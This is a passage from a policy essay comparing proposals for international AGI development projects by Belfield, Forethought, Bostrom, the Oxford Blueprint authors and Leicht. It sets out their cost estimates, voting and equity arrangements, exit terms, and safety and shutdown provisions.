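| 3. Growth | If the pilot succeeds, repeat with newer chips, deciding again every one to two years |
| 4. Consolidation | Bring in the remaining private and national projects by giving the partnership first, and perhaps exclusive, claim to the best chips |
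| 5. Agreements with adversaries | Offer countries such as China information and monitoring, but not membership |

Belfield estimates costs in 2023 dollars for successive generations of model, but not for the phases themselves. The generations' names refer to steps in scale, not to the products OpenAI has since released.

| Generation | Training run | Cluster | Cluster's power | Date of training run |
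|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $10,000–100,000 | $100,000–1 million | 10 kW | 2019 |
| GPT-3 | $1–10 million | $10–100 million | 1 MW | 2020 |
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion | 10 MW | 2022 |
| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion | 100 MW | 2025 |
| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion | 1 GW | 2028 |
| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion | 3–8 GW | 2030 |
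| GPT-8 | $100 billion–1 trillion | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | After 2030 |

Belfield compares the later sums with the F-35 and says its initial research and development cost $400 billion. That is about seven times the Pentagon's 2012 estimate, and the allies paid only a small part of the cost. The F-35 is therefore not a precedent for sharing development costs of hundreds of billions of dollars.

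Belfield expects the US to make the decisions after consulting its allies, because consensus could lead to gridlock and a vote could go against Washington. Allies could object or leave. The clusters would be in the US, protected by American security agencies. Members could use the finished model through a central service, or a licensed company or agency in each country could receive a copy of the weights and sell access to it.

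An ally's threat to leave would be strongest in the early phases, while the US still wants money for the next cluster. It would lose most of its force in Phase 4, because once the partnership has first claim on the best chips, a country that leaves can't easily train a frontier model itself, and it can't buy one from a competitor if the competitors have all joined. Belfield leaves refunds and the later use of shared models to the founding negotiations, so allies would need to settle those terms before Phase 4.

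### Forethought's project modelled on Intelsat

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project in which the US would have a majority of votes but not complete control. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026), who wrote the proposal, calls it work in progress that he does not plan to develop further.

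Intelsat was an intergovernmental organisation that built and owned a global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce.

Bostrom (2025) explains in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that Intelsat's members were shareholders whose votes were proportional to their investment and their use of the system. Rules also limited the largest members' power. A second chamber gave each country one vote, regions had quotas, and some decisions needed more than a simple majority. The US dominated at first, but other members gradually gained power.

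Under Forethought's proposal, voting power would depend only on investment. The programme's founding members would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population | 10% | Unclear for countries that have not joined |
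| Later buyers | 23% | Yes for countries, no for companies |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the US could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include which company builds the AI, what limits its design must respect, and when to deploy a model or release its weights. Forethought's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but its draft treaty does not.

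The omission matters because, until later buyers take up their 23%, the US would hold 52 of the 77 points already allotted, or 67.5%. If only those points counted, it could make major decisions alone. The same would happen if companies bought the whole 23%, since their shares carry no votes. Under the founders' rule, by contrast, the US would always need five of the other eight.

Members would promise not to train very large models outside the project without its approval. Countries that kept the same promise without joining would be "in good standing" and receive some profits and access to approved models. Countries that did neither would lose all AI-related trade. Half the computing would be in the US and half in the other founding countries.

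The draft has no rule for withdrawal. It is labelled interim and postpones the definitive arrangements until five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever comes first. By then the US might have little reason to renegotiate.

### Open global investment

Bostrom would leave development to one or more companies and let people and governments worldwide buy their shares. He regards this as close to the existing arrangement, and Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 brought that arrangement closer to his proposal.

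Investors would provide the money, so no government would have to pay. The company might issue three classes of share with equal rights to profit but 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the others might go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some of the 1,000-vote shares reserved for founders. No single country could own more than perhaps 20% of the company. Bostrom offers all these numbers only as illustrations.

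Unequal voting rights can greatly concentrate control. Suppose a company has 900 million shares of the first class, 90 million of the second and 10 million of the third. The third class makes up 1% of the shares but has about 85% of the votes. A country that bought 200 million first-class shares would own 20% of the company but have 1.7% of the votes.

Bostrom accepts that the host government might restrict sales abroad, so a foreign shareholder could receive dividends from a system that its own hospitals are not allowed to use.

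Bostrom would have the host government promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreign investors to sell. If some data centres were abroad, the government would lose more by breaking those promises. Bostrom thinks American property law may protect foreign investors better than a treaty, because Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, whereas the constitution requires compensation for seized property. But compensation would not restore an investor's votes, and Bostrom notes that the US has frozen foreign assets in security crises.

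One reader objected online that the model legitimises a huge windfall for founders and early investors who, in the reader's view, have made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that they had invested under the existing rules, and that governments could tax enormous gains at higher rates. Another reader argued that insiders can use a company for their own political ends. Bostrom answered that officials misuse their positions too, so critics would need to show that the problem is worse in companies.

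### Two plans without the United States

#### The Oxford Blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of mid-sized economies that have researchers, data and computing but cannot stay at the frontier alone. Its 29 authors include several Oxford researchers and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Under the Blueprint, members would contribute money, computing, data or staff. Their contributions might determine their licensing rights, an arrangement borrowed from CERN. A few central sites would do most of the work, and countries could join as full members or as research partners. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. The Blueprint proposes no voting formula or exit terms.

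It projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. These are the costs of one run and one cluster, not annual budgets. A developer also pays for experiments, failed attempts and staff.

Abecassis and colleagues expect such a programme to recruit well because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China. The 87 include people who left their home countries long ago, so the figure measures ties to those countries rather than willingness to return.

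#### Leicht's Moonshot

Leicht (2026) gives a far higher estimate in *The Moonshot*, about $500 billion over four years for an allied frontier project. He published the essay in June, just after the export order that shut down Fable 5.

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Rented computing before the data centres open | 25 |
| Electricity, grid improvements and power generation | 13 |
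| Staff | 65 |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Use of foreign AI agents | 3 |
| Payments and subsidies to limit political opposition | 80 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The items add up to roughly the advertised sum, but Leicht stresses that they are his own guesses and that he is not an expert on data centres. In the staff budget, the $10 billion for about 150 senior researchers looks too high, since paying them $5–8 million a year each would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years. The difference is only about 1% of the total budget.

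The data centres affect the total cost much more. Leicht assumes about 3 million advanced chips drawing 5–6 gigawatts, at $50 billion or more per gigawatt. The data centres would cost $150–180 billion at the $30 billion expected for the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, which would bring the whole project to about $360–390 billion. Leicht expects the project to pay more than that rate because it would lack experience and enter a crowded market. The Abu Dhabi figure may also cover less equipment.

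He budgets $75–80 billion a year for bought and rented computing, close to the $70.7 billion Anthropic owes under its purchase commitments and leases in the year to September 2027. His $500 billion is therefore a reasonable estimate of the cost of matching one leading developer, though governments would probably have to keep subsidising the project after the four years.

The EU, Canada and Australia would form the core of the project and invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join. Governments would pay most of the cost and own the resulting company. Each country would appoint a senior politician to deal with the project, while the company's leaders would run the technical work. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access but would not have full voting rights. Members that left early would lose their equity, a penalty meant to stop Washington from tempting them away one at a time.

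#### Why the prices differ

The Blueprint's projections imply that buying the leading cluster every year from 2025 to 2028 would cost about $40 billion, roughly a seventh of Leicht's figure for chips and data centres. Leicht is estimating the cost of a complete rival to an American developer, while Abecassis and colleagues hope to need less by choosing promising research directions and sharing existing machines. Five planned EU sites would have at least 500,000 chips in total, a sixth of the number Leicht wants.

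They also argue that the investment would be worthwhile even if the partnership fell short of the frontier, because it would bring better infrastructure, skilled staff and bargaining power. Leicht disagrees, arguing that a trailing model would not solve the problem if the US withheld its best models, and that importing would be cheaper if the US sold them. His reasoning is too strict, since he himself recommends a weaker fallback model in case of a cut-off. But a fallback would not give its owners military or economic parity, so a government should know whether it is buying a fallback or seeking parity.

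Leicht does not expect governments to fund the Moonshot. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj calls his essay the best thing written on the subject but warns that it may become an argument for doing nothing. Leicht had foreseen that some readers would take the essay as proof that the idea cannot work, and he recommends access deals in the meantime. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Leicht and Dean Ball argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

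### Votes, access and exit compared

| Proposal | Money | Votes | Access | Exit | Lead state's veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | US, allies, companies and investors | No fixed votes; the US decides after consultation | Central service or licensed copies in member countries | Allowed; no refund terms | US can block anything |
| Forethought | Members buy equity | By equity; two-thirds for major decisions | Members and countries in good standing | No rule | US can block anything and decide ordinary matters alone |
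| Bostrom | Private and public investors | By number and class of shares | As a customer, if the host allows sales | Sell the shares | Host can block development or sale by law |
| Oxford Blueprint | Members, in money or in kind | Not settled | Licences, central service or publication | Not settled | No designated lead state |
| Leicht | Mainly members' treasuries | Full votes for the coalition; no formula | Member governments first; guaranteed for some outside funders | Early leavers lose their equity | None inside; the US could block chip exports |

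Consider a country that provides 5% of a $500 billion programme, or $25 billion.

In Belfield's partnership, the country could not block any decisions. It would be consulted, could use the model and might get a licensed copy. If it left, it would lose access to later models and might not recover its money. Its influence would depend on what it supplied besides money. The Netherlands, with its chipmaking equipment, could press the US much harder than a country that contributed only cash.

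Under Forethought's rules, a small member with a 5% stake would receive 5% of the profits, or $1 billion if the project paid out $20 billion. It could not block an ordinary decision, and to block a major one it would need the support of members holding more than another 28% of the votes. If it were one of the nine founders and the founders' rule applied, it would need the support of only three other founders, so its founder status would help it block major decisions more than its equity would. The draft does not say whether a member that left would get its money back or remain bound by the limits on training, so it is unclear what the member would lose by leaving.

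In Bostrom's model, $25 billion would buy 5% of a company worth $500 billion. If all the shares were of the first class in the earlier example, the country would have 0.4% of the votes and could not block any decision. It could leave whenever it found a buyer, giving up only future profits and its small vote. This model offers the country the easiest exit but the least protection for its supply of AI.

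The Blueprint would probably give a contributing country licences in proportion to its contribution. The country could block any decision under a consensus rule but would need many allies if votes were weighted by contribution, so it should not pay before the founders choose a voting rule. In Leicht's project, a country that contributed 5% of the funding would own 5% of the company if equity followed contributions. If it left after two years of equal payments, it could lose its stake and the $12.5 billion it had spent. It might also have trouble replacing the project's model if Washington had cut off access to American models.

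### Why a leader would share control

Belfield's first argument is cost, but private investors have so far kept funding frontier AI, as Anthropic's flotation showed. The stronger argument is that allies control things money cannot quickly replace, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chip factories, skilled researchers and spare electricity. They could contribute these to a rival project, though Belfield admits that Japan and South Korea could hardly do so while relying on American troops.

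Forethought adds that allies might also threaten the US, either by using their chip supplies as leverage or by closing their markets to American AI. It concedes that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to act differently if they believe another country is about to gain overwhelming power. However, the US would then also value control more, which would weaken the appeal of Forethought's offer, since it attracts Washington mainly by asking it to give up so little.

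Allies have a historical reason to want more than promises. Bostrom recounts that Britain and the US agreed during the Second World War to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after it ended, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946 and Britain had to build its own bomb.

Forethought tries to prevent a repeat with technical controls. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. These controls may not work against the host. A model has to run on chips to be useful, so hardware in American data centres would have to keep the weights secret from the American government. Forethought says its encryption plan depends on technical feasibility.

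Companies also need reasons to join. Belfield proposes letting them profit from the partnership and eventually directing the best chips to it, which would be a serious threat to companies that stayed out. Forethought proposes paying a developer to carry out training runs three to ten times larger than the developer could otherwise afford. Bostrom asks the least of companies, since they would keep running their own projects, but his model requires the US government to give up powers over them. In June 2026 the government did the opposite when it used export law against Anthropic.

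The two plans without the US avoid this bargain but still depend on American chips. Leicht would have the participating countries threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if the US stopped selling them chips, and he hopes Nvidia would lobby for its customers. He calls this a highly risky bet. It would also use up leverage that the same countries need for access deals.

### Keeping pace with private developers

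Belfield's partnership would choose its next cluster every one to two years. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling about every four months, it will double three to six times between those decisions. Ordering chips one generation ahead would help, but the partners would also have to forecast what they will need.

Forethought's proposal relies on the US majority to make decisions quickly. That works for hiring or construction, but deploying a model counts as a major decision, so the project might need a two-thirds vote every few months. Members could instead approve a general standard once and let the managers release any model that met it, but they would then need a quick way to settle disputes over test results.

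One of Bostrom's main arguments for using companies is that they move faster than international bodies. He admits that regulators may then fall behind, and suggests regular meetings with a government task force, officials inside the company or a permanent oversight board. However, close oversight by one government would leave foreign shareholders with even less relative influence.

The Blueprint promises streamlined governance and operational freedom for its managers but doesn't explain who could overrule them. Leicht separates the company from its government sponsors more clearly. His structure could probably make technical decisions quickly, but many parliaments and ministries would still have to find $500 billion and agree on sites. He thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch, which leaves little time for a budget dispute.

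### Cooperation and racing

A partnership among the leading developers could reduce racing between them. Belfield expects consolidation to leave perhaps one allied project instead of four, with enough of a lead to spend time on safety. An adversary might also fear a surprise attack less, because the US would struggle to prepare one secretly with so many partners. Belfield accepts that China could still feel threatened, and that a single project would concentrate power and limit experiments.

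Forethought wants the same lead but would speed up development to get it. MacAskill would gladly accept AGI sooner if its developers could then slow down or stop at critical moments. This trade is dangerous because development would speed up first, and the members would still have to agree to use their lead for caution. A rival that expected no such agreement would have reason to race harder. Intelsat also did not stop the Soviet Union and other socialist countries from building their own system, Intersputnik, or several countries from launching national or regional satellites.

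Bostrom hopes that rivals who own shares will feel less need to compete, but concedes that owning shares would not currently persuade them to stop their own projects. The Blueprint and the Moonshot would add a competitor. Abecassis and colleagues think a responsible project could improve standards elsewhere by attracting scarce researchers. That is possible, but an American developer could also shorten its safety tests if it saw an allied rival catching up.

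Sharing a model among many countries also makes theft easier. One commenter on a forum copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a multilateral project would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make the idea undesirable. To address this problem, Forethought's later proposal includes splitting the model's weights and very strong security. Belfield would keep the clusters in the US and vet staff intrusively, but expects such measures to slow research and put off recruits.

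### Binding the strongest partner to safety rules

In the partnership Belfield proposes, experts would assess the risks before each training run and test the model during and after it. Allies would see the evidence and could object to a dangerous release. The US could still release the model, and the allies' only formal response would be to leave the partnership.

Forethought would require a two-thirds vote for the safety policy and for limits on the AI's design, including a ban on making it loyal to one country or person. This would restrain the US only if it could not reach two-thirds alone. The shutdown switches would be a stronger restraint, but Forethought does not specify how many founders must agree to use them. If one is enough, a country with 1% of the votes could stop the entire project, perhaps over a trade dispute. If all nine must agree, the US could veto any shutdown. Bostrom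 describes a compromise in which the data centres keep running only while a set number of countries send regular approval codes. A large enough group could then halt them by withholding codes, but no single country could.

Bostrom's model gives both the company and its host government a veto over a dangerous system. He sees this as an advantage over a state-run project, which needs only the government's approval. The two vetoes protect against a reckless company or a reckless government, but not if both are reckless. Foreign shareholders could object only through their votes, their own market rules or any data centres they host.

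The Blueprint makes responsible development a goal but sets no penalty for abandoning it. Under Leicht's plan, politicians would tell the company which policy limits it must not cross, but he does not explain what happens if a large funder wants to cross one. Either plan could adopt Belfield's staged funding and make each payment depend on agreed safety tests. Members would have to accept that they might lose their place at the frontier if a test failed, and Leicht considers that place the only reason to build the project.
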